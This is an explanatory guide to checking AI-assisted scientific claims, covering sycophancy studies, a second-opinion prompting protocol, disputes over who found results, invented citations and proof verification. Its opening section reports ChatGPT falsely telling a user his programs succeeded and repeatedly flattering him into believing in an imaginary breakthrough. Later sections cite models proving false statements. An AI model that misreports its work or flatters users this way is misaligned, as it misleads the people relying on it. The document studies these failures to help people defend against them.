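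Brooks remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the insight. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, counts only 36 messages between the first question about pi and the reply that Brooks had "pierced the veil". Brooks spent about 300 hours in the conversation over the next three weeks. He and the chatbot developed "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time, and the chatbot told him the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. At first ChatGPT wrote real programs to test this. When the programs made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks, who had no training in computing, could not tell that the reports were false. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the work for the Times and found that it confused the technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

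Brooks had doubts throughout and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional. It answered "not even remotely crazy", and when he objected that he had never finished high school, it brought up Leonardo da Vinci. A week later he asked whether the theory existed only inside a role-playing loop, and it told him he was "deep in the woods of something real". At its urging he wrote to security agencies and cryptographers. When almost nobody replied, the chatbot gave an ad hoc explanation like Barnes's, telling him that people were silent because the findings were so serious.

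The people around him could not settle the question either, because none of them could judge the mathematics. Some old friends got excited when they saw screenshots, while his brother told him to snap out of it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he began to doubt his discovery when the experts stayed silent.

He also consulted Google's chatbot Gemini. At first he described the theory in what he later realised were leading terms, and Gemini answered that if the theory were viable he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked a more neutral, hypothetical question. If he had created a framework that let ChatGPT solve complex problems with historic efficiency, what were the odds that it was incorrect? Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "approaching 0%". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that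 none of it was real.

Hill and Freedman attributed Gemini's second answer to its coming fresh to the story, and they had some evidence for this. When they gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked for the next reply, both replied much as ChatGPT had. But Gemini was also outside the conversation when it gave Brooks its first answer, which flattered him. A fresh model was therefore not enough. It probably mattered just as much that his second question no longer pointed to the answer he wanted.

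Even the second answer deserved less weight than it seems to have had. Gemini had only a description, with no proof or program to examine, so it was in effect estimating how likely any claim of that kind is to be true. ChatGPT's confession deserved even less weight, because Brooks already believed he had been fooled and the chatbot was agreeing with him, as it had throughout.

Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

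Few people go as far as Brooks, but he was not alone. Sharma and colleagues grouped similar conversations from December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One group consists of supposed breakthroughs in physics, mathematics, cryptography and computing. Over 15 to 60 exchanges, Claude answered with words such as "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL", and users who had started out unsure ended up announcing that they had explained dark matter or proved that P equals NP. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many conversations this group contains. Across all the conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, they found that Claude mostly endorsed users' own claims and rarely invented facts outright.

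### Examples chosen to fit the guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose someone forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot supplies a new example, and the person multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the example's likelihood ratio. This works if the example was drawn from the world without regard to the hypothesis. But if the chatbot picked it because it fits the hypothesis, the person is counting their own guess as evidence.

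Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. People see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to find the rule behind them. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two.

The illusion can be large. Suppose the numbers stop at 100. There are then 125,000 ordered triples of even numbers, counting those with repeats, and only 48 of them go up by two. If the chatbot offers 8-10-12, someone who takes it for a random example will calculate that it is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit the guess would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the real likelihood ratio is 1. A single random example from the true rule would almost certainly have refuted the narrow one.

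Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, conversations of this kind don't change how many people believe each rule. If 700 people in 1,000 start with the narrow rule and 300 with the true one, the expected split afterwards is still 700 to 300. But people who keep getting examples that fit their guess become surer of it, whether it is right or wrong.

In the experiment, 557 people played three rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed its rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups.

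| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with orders to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special orders | 5.9% |

People using ordinary GPT-5.1 did about as badly as those using the version instructed to confirm, while people who got random sequences found the rule five times as often. Confidence rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with random sequences. Most people in the random group still didn't find the rule, but on the whole they no longer thought they had.

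GPT-5.1's choice of examples held people back, and a user cannot detect that from a chatbot's tone. Every sequence it gave obeyed the true rule, so it told nobody anything false about the numbers. Praise does not seem to have caused the problem, since people did no worse with the version told to flatter them than with the ordinary one. Telling the chatbot to contradict participants also helped less than taking the choice of examples away from it altogether. Someone who tells a chatbot to play devil's advocate therefore still needs evidence from elsewhere.

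The experiment was a five-minute game with nothing at stake, and the comparison between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was not among the planned tests. The experiment also does not show why GPT-5.1 behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest training on approval as one cause, but a model may also treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or favour whatever fits the conversation so far.

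### Judges that seldom give a low mark

Asking a model for a neutral judgement has a further problem. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) contacted the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints, papers posted before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted from each paper the puzzle it set out to solve, without the answer, and 26 models proposed hypotheses. The scientists then rated five of these from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true, and rated how willing they would be to pursue each one. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

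The models hardly ever proposed that a supposed effect or difference was absent (a null hypothesis). Scientists rarely propose a null either (0.8% of papers), but every model did so less often. For nine in ten of the papers that did propose one, none of the models did. Training on approval may not be the cause, because models without that last stage of training did not consistently propose more nulls. Scientists mostly publish the effects they find, so the models' training data contains comparatively little about effects that turned out not to exist.

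How well the models judge hypotheses matters more to someone vetting a claim. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research rated the hypotheses under the same instructions as the scientists. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely spread out their marks. The models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini's average novelty scores were 6.67 for the machine-written hypotheses and 4.36 for the authors'.

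The scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and some may have marked them down for it. Experts also often disagree with each other. In reviews for 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. Anyone's opinion on whether an idea is promising is therefore fairly weak evidence. A specific objection, such as that the third equation is wrong, is more useful because somebody can check it.

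The models named in these studies all date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. There has been some progress. Reducing sycophancy was one of OpenAI's aims for GPT-5 in August 2025. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later posed as a user with delusions, and 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that a newer ChatGPT model and Claude responded cautiously, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions. But GPT-5.1, released after GPT-5, still gave people examples that fitted their guesses. A model can stop gushing and still do this, so a cooler tone does not show that its judgement has become independent.

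### The procedure

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, by eggsyntax, gives the best-known protocol for getting a second opinion. The version below adds reasons from the evidence above.

1. Put the claim, the evidence and any calculations into one document that makes sense by itself. A model that gets only a description can say little more than how often such things turn out to be true.

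2. Open a strong current model that has had no part in the work, preferably on a new account. Failing that, turn off memory, personalisation and custom instructions.

3. Decide how much the answer will count before seeing it, and write that down. In the earlier worked example, approval by a fresh model tripled the odds and rejection divided them by seven. Someone who has fixed numbers like these beforehand will find it harder to treat praise as proof and criticism as a misunderstanding.

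4. Present the work as someone else's. Batista and Griffiths cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which merely adding "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average. The prompt that eggsyntax supplies speaks only of "the attached project". It asks for a 200-word summary, then whether the project is scientifically valid and novel, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is right. It adds that some people do real research with language models and others have fooled themselves, and asks which this is. The model has to give a probability for each possibility and finish with an email to the author.

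5. Do not take a critical answer back to the first model for a rebuttal. It will probably write a persuasive one. Ask the new model what would fix the problems, and keep the exchange short, because it too may start to flatter once it is clear what the user hopes for.

Brooks broke the last rule and still realized his breakthrough wasn't real, but only because he kept taking ChatGPT's rebuttals back to Gemini. If he had stopped after ChatGPT's first reply, he would have had another reason to believe in it.

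eggsyntax gives no figures for how often the prompt passes a bad project or fails a good one, so its reliability is uncertain. One reader tried it on their own essay, which argued that ageing is largely a side effect of protection against cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a fresh account, called the essay masterful. GPT-5 Thinking rated its validity moderate to high if the author corrected several overstatements. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but 2 for novelty, because biologists had studied the idea for decades, and the reader thought this assessment was the most accurate. eggsyntax had seen similar results and planned to stop recommending Gemini. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare a long machine-written essay with several well-known ones, and it ranked the machine-written essay first. When the reader instead asked for help filtering out spam from cranks, ChatGPT classed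 the essay as crank work.

These are anecdotes, but they suggest an easy addition to the protocol, which is to check the model's scoring on projects whose quality is already known. Before trusting a verdict, you can run the same prompt in separate new chats on a project of the same kind that is known to be wrong, and on one that is sound but little known. LessWrong, the forum where the protocol appeared, keeps a public page of rejected posts that could supply the wrong projects. If the bad project scores about as well as the new claim, the score carries almost no information.

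### Objections to the protocol

Some readers worried that the advice would discourage people with sound ideas. One had been heavily involved in a project that matched many of the warning signs on eggsyntax's list, and described feeling crushed and humiliated on reading it. This reader kept going, heard nothing from any expert, and decided to prepare the work for peer review because reviewers would at least have to read it. Another argued that good ideas often look foolish at first, and that a model will favour whatever sounds clever.

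In reply, eggsyntax called the thought of discouraging a future Richard Feynman horrifying, but added that models given the prompt still tend to give projects the benefit of the doubt. The protocol is meant as a first pass for work with basic faults, such as a formula that adds quantities in different units. Spelling out every exception would also give people who have been fooled an easy way to exempt themselves. That seems a fair answer for the worst cases, but less so for an unusual idea without obvious faults. A fresh model's rejection of such an idea should make it seem less likely to be right, but shouldn't end the inquiry. The warning signs mostly describe the author and the conversation, which can't show that an idea is false.

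A second objection was that nobody should decide beforehand how much an answer will count. If a model criticizes part of a project, the author should think about whether the criticism is right. eggsyntax answered that people in this position have usually had plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole, and that without a prior commitment they will find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome one. Each side is right about a different part of the answer. The author should decide in advance how much the overall verdict will count, because they have no independent way to check it. They should decide how much a reported error counts only after someone has worked through the step in question, and one real error at a crucial point outweighs any number of favourable verdicts.

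### When to ask a person, and how

A fresh model is most useful for finding errors visible in the document, and much less useful when the answer depends on things nobody has written down. Bao and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about dead ends is in failed experiments, abandoned notebooks and talk within laboratories, and that little of it reaches a model's training data. A specialist may know that three groups have tried a method and quietly given up. An informal proof that no proof checker has accepted also needs a specialist, and for pure mathematics eggsyntax suggests only seeking feedback elsewhere. It also makes sense to consult a specialist when fresh models disagree, or before doing anything expensive or hard to take back, such as filing a patent or warning a security agency. Someone who has begun to lose sleep or skip meals over a discovery, as Brooks did,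 should talk to a doctor or someone close to them first.

Specialists now get many of these messages, so each one has to be quick to judge. eggsyntax recommends the shortest, simplest statement of the hypothesis, a brief account of the tests it has passed, links to the data and analysis, and one sentence on why the result matters. Claims of importance put experts off, especially long ones. The sender can also link to the fresh model's evaluation and invite the specialist to repeat it. A physicist who commented on the post would also want to see that the sender knows the current state of the field and has compared the idea with existing data. Another reader suggested showing one or two small results and asking what to do next, since a specialist can answer that without endorsing anything.

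Silence is hard to interpret, because busy people ignore good messages as well as bad ones. A refusal to get involved does not necessarily mean the person thinks the idea is bad. In the study by Bao and colleagues, highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI's hypotheses, although they did not rate the hypotheses any lower.

Brooks did nearly everything wrong in his messages. In one, he announced that his system had "successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", and he had added "independent researcher" to his profile at the chatbot's suggestion. The one cryptography expert who engaged with him sent some puzzles to crack. A single correct solution would have been stronger evidence than everything in his disclosure package, and he could have tried to produce one before writing to anybody.

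## Find out whether the result is new and who found it

If Brooks had solved one of the cryptographer's puzzles, the cryptographer would still have had to ask whether the solution came from chronoarithmics or from an ordinary textbook method. A correct result may not be a discovery, because somebody may have already published it. The model may also have received the answer through its training data or a user's conversations, which is a kind of data leakage, where information about the answer reaches a model that was supposed to work without it. Or the result may be new but routine, despite a grand name. Checking whether the result is correct will not expose any of these problems, because a proof is valid regardless of who found it first.

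### Ten open problems with published solutions

In October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved an Erdős problem by finding that someone had already solved it about twenty years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that thousands of GPT-5 queries had turned up solutions to ten problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website, and partial progress on eleven others. Sellke was continuing a discussion of literature searches, but someone who saw only his post could think GPT-5 had produced ten new proofs. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, passed on the news by writing that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

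Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted the post. Bubeck clarified that GPT-5 had only found solutions in the literature, but said this was still valuable because searching the literature is so hard.

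The mistake came from the words "found" and "open", not from misjudging a proof, and it grew when people passed on the news without the papers. Each of the ten solutions had been published with an author and a date, so asking who wrote the proof, and when, would have prevented it.

Bubeck was right that the search was valuable, because a proof that nobody can find is no use to someone who needs the theorem. But AI can do more than find old papers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Erdős problems that had stood for decades are now being solved at a rate of several a month.

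A proof's origin is harder to establish when a model writes it out without naming a source, as Aletheia did for four problems that turned out to have earlier human solutions. The model may have worked out the proof itself or learned it in training, and the text can look the same either way.

### The repeats beside the enzyme

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The work took 21.5 hours and 949 sessions of the model Claude Mythos 5. One agent carried out each task and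 another reviewed it. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

An agent found the pattern on a tangent, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, and searched for earlier papers. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on the partner gene and the array.

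The layout resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the sequences between the repeats supply the guides that direct the system to the DNA it cuts. Anthropic's scientists found that the ART array also produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, which suggests that they have a function.

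Their function is still unknown. The team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs, and nobody has shown ART editing a gene. An obvious test is to delete the array and see whether the virus does worse.

Accounts of who did the work also vary. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares this with the technical report, which divides the work in two: the search ran without human intervention, but in the later phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the discovery was mostly, though not entirely, Claude's. Anyone who calls the discovery autonomous should therefore specify that they mean the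 search.

### What the Copenhagen team had

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He first found them in 2022 in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". Bot Mutiny reports that the team had published none of this work but had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

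The four years refer to the enzymes, which Anthropic did not claim to have discovered. Mestre said of the array, "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports the stronger claim that Mestre described the system itself in 2022. Priority depends on the date of the team's earliest record of the repeats and the partner gene together.

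Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biologists have no access to such transcripts. Since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed training on chats if the user's settings permit it, so the denial depends on what data this particular model was trained on, which outsiders cannot check.

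The headlines exaggerate the conflict between the two accounts. Mestre says his team had seen the pattern, and Anthropic says nobody had published it. Both can be true if the Copenhagen team saw it first and Anthropic found it independently and published it first. The accounts would conflict only if Mestre's material had reached the model or the people directing it.

Mestre has since said explicitly that he cannot show this. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) summarises a CNN interview in which he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding" but did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He suspected that the search relied more on existing research and human guidance than the words "autonomous discovery" suggest. CNN asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. Anthropic posted its paper on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints,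 on 11 October. As of mid-October, no outsider had been able to compare the two bodies of work because Mestre's was still unpublished.

The resemblance by itself is weak evidence of a leak. If the repeats are obvious to anyone who looks at the DNA beside this enzyme, two groups that look will probably both see them. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field know about these systems, which makes an independent rediscovery more likely but also less impressive. The same mistake about where a repeat begins would be better evidence of copying, because two groups reading the same DNA have no particular reason to get it wrong in the same way. So would a private nickname turning up in an agent's notes.

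### How much a pattern is worth

Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" regardless of who found the result first. Lucas Harrington wrote, in a post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, adds in Anthropic's favour that reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and that it is notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do it.

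CRISPR's own history supports both views. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka described its repeats in 1987, and twenty years passed before experiments showed that bacteria use them to resist viruses. The gene-editing tool came five years after that. An unexplained row of repeats can therefore lead to something very important, but nobody could have known that in 1987, and many other unexplained patterns in DNA have led nowhere. Comparing ART with CRISPR makes ART sound as important as what the later experiments found, when it is still at the stage CRISPR had reached in 1987. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer who reviewed Anthropic's paper, was more measured, calling the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation.

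Rewriting the announcement without any comparison to a famous result is a simple way to catch an inflated name. Here, the new version might read, "Agents found an array of repeats and a partner gene beside a known enzyme, and nobody knows what they do." Most of the objections do not apply to that sentence, and it would still interest a specialist.

### A proof that stands and a disputed origin

Two weeks before the ART announcement, on 8 September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a proof checker has accepted it. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of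 unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

Neither account affects whether the proof is correct. They describe different ways an idea could have reached OpenAI, and each needs its own evidence. Training dates could show whether Buckmaster's prompts could have entered the model, but not what one person may have told another. Checking that would require the instructions OpenAI gave its agents and dated records of who knew what. Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof without the outside force in November, which shows what they could do by then but not what OpenAI had heard in the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Until the records come out, it is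 fair to say that OpenAI published a valid proof whose origin is in dispute.

### How to search

The first step is to ask a model for the ten closest published results and how each differs from the claim. Someone can check that list, unlike a pleasing answer to "Is this new?" The request also relies on something GPT-5 did well in October 2025, which was finding earlier published work. The prompt should state the claim in one precise sentence and leave out the name its author has given it.

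Earlier work is often hard to find because it uses a different name. A search for "array-associated reverse transcriptases", for example, would not have found notes about jumbotrons. In 1994 Mary Tai published a method in *Diabetes Care* for finding the area under a patient's blood sugar curve. It was the trapezoidal rule, which cuts the area into narrow strips and is taught in first calculus courses. A search for papers on blood sugar curves might well have missed the rule, because mathematicians had no reason to mention diabetes. Someone vetting a claim can ask a model how a statistician, an engineer or a mathematician of the 1930s would have described the same idea, and then search under each description. Searching for the object itself helps even more. Biologists can look up a DNA sequence directly, and mathematicians can enter the first few terms of a sequence of whole numbers in the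 On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

A search can prove that a result is old by finding it in an earlier paper, but an empty search only makes it more likely that the result is new. Suppose a search finds four out of five existing solutions. It will come back empty for every new result and for one in five old ones, so an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of novelty. Only 4 of Aletheia's 13 correct and relevant answers were new, so the starting odds are 4 to 9. An empty search raises them to 20 to 9, or a 69% chance that the result is new. Repeating the search with the same words adds almost no evidence because it will miss the same papers, but a search in another field's vocabulary can still add a good deal.

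The next step is to open every paper on the list, because some may not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the largest audit so far, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in a large archive of journal articles, and searched for each cited title in the main scholarly databases. Some real references always fail to match, so they subtracted the failure rate from before chatbots were widely used. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The method cannot show which individual references are invented, and the total is probably too low because it counts only titles that do not exist.

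By August 2025, nearly one reference in fifty on SSRN, a preprint server for the social sciences, was invented, compared with about one in 370 in the journal archive. Invented references mostly appear one or two at a time in papers whose other references are real, so readers can't avoid them just by distrusting sloppy papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented citations get past the moderators of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85% of the invented citations remained in the published versions. A famous scientist's name doesn't show that a citation is real, because invented citations that name real scientists tend to name those who publish a great deal.

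In a search for earlier work, an invented citation can make a new result look old, and an author may give up a real discovery because of it. It can also make a false claim look as if earlier research supports it. A real paper can mislead too, if its theorem needs an extra condition or answers a slightly different question. So the person checking has to find the page where the result appears and compare it with the claim, line by line if necessary.

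The next step is to ask specialists, chosen by what they work on. Zhang is an eminent judge of CRISPR-like systems, but researchers who study bacterial reverse transcriptases were the most likely to recognise ART. Mestre had been publishing on these enzymes since 2020, so a search by author would have led to Copenhagen even though a search for the pattern found nothing. A useful question is "Have you seen this under any name, published or not?" Specialists may be reluctant to reveal unpublished work to a competitor, but a journal editor or another neutral person can sometimes ask on the author's behalf.

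The last step is to ask whoever announced the result for the records of how the model reached it. Each record covers only some of the ways the model could have got the answer from elsewhere.

| Possible source of the answer | Records to request | What they cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A page the agent read during the work | The full log of searches, files and pages opened | Something the model had learned in training |
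| A publication in the training data | The model version and the data cut-off date for every stage of training | An obscure earlier paper that nobody has thought to look for |
| A user's conversations | Dates and data settings of the conversations, and whether the developer trained this model on chats | An idea that people passed on by word of mouth |
| The people running the system | Every prompt, including those from failed runs, and a note of who chose the direction | What the team had read or heard before the first prompt |

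An agent's own account of how it found something is not a substitute for these. The agent could have written its note about seeing the repeats "by eye" whether it came across them unprepared or its training had taught it where to look. It would be more informative to rerun the search with the same brief, no web access, and a model whose training ended before the earlier work existed. If that model finds the same result, the result did not depend on a leak. If it fails, the older model may just be weaker, so the failure means little without several attempts and a comparison of the two models on unrelated tasks.

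Few announcements come with all of this. When the records are missing, the author can still describe the search, for example: "We looked in these databases under these terms up to 1 October, asked two specialists in the field, and found no earlier account." Readers can check that statement, and anyone who knows of an older paper can see where the search missed it.

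## Check a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so anyone with the training can check it without trusting its author. Checking a proof is also usually much easier than finding it. This makes AI claims easier to settle in mathematics than in other fields. Mathematicians can find out whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct without the company's records, however the dispute over credit ends. Langmuir, by contrast, had to travel to Columbia to check Barnes's counts, because the flashes left no trace.

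Checking a proof can take a specialist months, so it makes sense to begin with checks that take minutes. Testing the claim on small cases takes the least work. The next step is to check by calculation any explicit counterexample the claim includes, and then to look for conflicts with known theorems. Writing the proof out for proof-checking software takes more work, and having specialists re-derive it usually takes the most.

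### Small cases

A claim about every whole number can be tested on small cases such as 0, 1 and 2. A single failure refutes the claim, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is true. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so someone who tried only those forty cases might well announce that it always gives primes. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

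Zero, one, the empty set and a pair of equal numbers are good cases to try first, because authors usually have a more typical case in mind when they write. A model can write a program that tries a million more cases. The person checking the proof should run the program and read the output themselves, because Brooks got false reports from ChatGPT that his programs were succeeding.

Testing the proof itself on a small case also helps. If the argument covers every n, a reader can set n = 3 and work out each line with numbers. If a line comes out false, the mistake is in that line or an earlier one, and the reader can know this without understanding the rest.

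### Three points that land in the same place

The July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that a check can take very little work. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, is roughly the factor by which the map stretches volume near each point. Where it is not zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places, so it can be undone locally. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, the conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first one everywhere.

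On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables for which this is false. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives the map in a few lines of code that check it. It sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

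u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The first of two things to check is that the determinant is constant. The calculation involves taking nine derivatives and multiplying out. Every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2. This takes about an hour by hand and under a second with algebra software.

The second is that two different points land in the same place. In fact, three do: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the middle one, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then:

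- u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. This does not settle the two-variable case.

Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on the proof checker Lean, told Fortune (2026) that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke up. Ramos and colleagues checked it again in Isabelle, another proof checker. When a result can be checked this way, the reputation of the model or person behind it hardly matters.

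Most open problems ask for a proof that covers infinitely many cases, and then there is no single object to substitute.

### Arguments that prove too much

A reader who can't follow a whole proof can still check whether the same argument would prove something known to be false. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If a supposed proof never uses the condition that n is greater than 2, it would also rule out solutions for n = 2. But 3² + 4² = 5², so the proof must be wrong. The reader can ask a fresh model to find the first step that fails when n is 2, then check that step.

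Only a conflict with a theorem is grounds for rejecting the claim. A conflict with what experts believe or what a model learned in training is a reason to look harder. Shortly after Alpöge's announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the Jacobian conjecture to be true before the counterexample appeared. Claude answered that no counterexample existed and the problem was still open, presumably because its training data predated the announcement. Anyone who had vetted the claim by asking Claude would have rejected a result that they could have confirmed by hand.

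### Models that prove false statements

Models can produce convincing proofs of false statements, so asking one whether a proof is right is easy but risky. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev measured how often models do this. They took problems from that year's mathematics competitions and had a model change each one into a request to prove something false but plausible. An expert then corrected the altered versions, and the researchers gave about 500 of them to a range of models.

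The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time, and the worst, DeepSeek V3.1, about 70% of the time. Models did this more often when the original problem was too hard for them, which is a bad sign for research, where the problems are harder still. Telling models to check the statement first reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

Given these numbers, a proof from GPT-5 was by itself only limited evidence that a statement was true. Even if GPT-5 had offered a proof of every true statement, it would have been only 100/29, or about 3.4, times as likely to offer one for a true statement as for a false one. A fresh model's approval was about equally strong evidence in the earlier worked example.

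GPT-5 is now several generations old, and the newer evidence is less direct. In July 2026 Buzzard told Fortune that models still tended to cover gaps in long proofs with plausible filler because, unlike a human colleague, they have no reputation to lose. Models have also become useful for finding such gaps. She and Wang (2026) describe KAPPA, a system in which agents read a statistics paper, pick out its theorems and try to prove them in Lean. It found the known errors in their test papers, along with some missing conditions, but the test set was small and the researchers knew about the errors in advance.

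Anyone can run a small version of the BrokenMath test on their own claim by asking the model to prove the statement in one new chat and to disprove it in another. If the model returns a confident proof each time, at least one proof is wrong, and the model's confidence doesn't help identify which. If it offers a proof of one side and finds a specific obstacle to the other, that is mild evidence for the side with the proof, and someone can examine the obstacle.

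### What Lean certifies

A proof checker removes the need to judge whether an argument sounds convincing. In Lean the check works as follows.

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language. Every term in it needs a definition, and most definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics.
2. A person or a model writes the proof, mostly as short commands such as "simplify both sides". Lean expands these into a complete record of logical steps.
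3. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.
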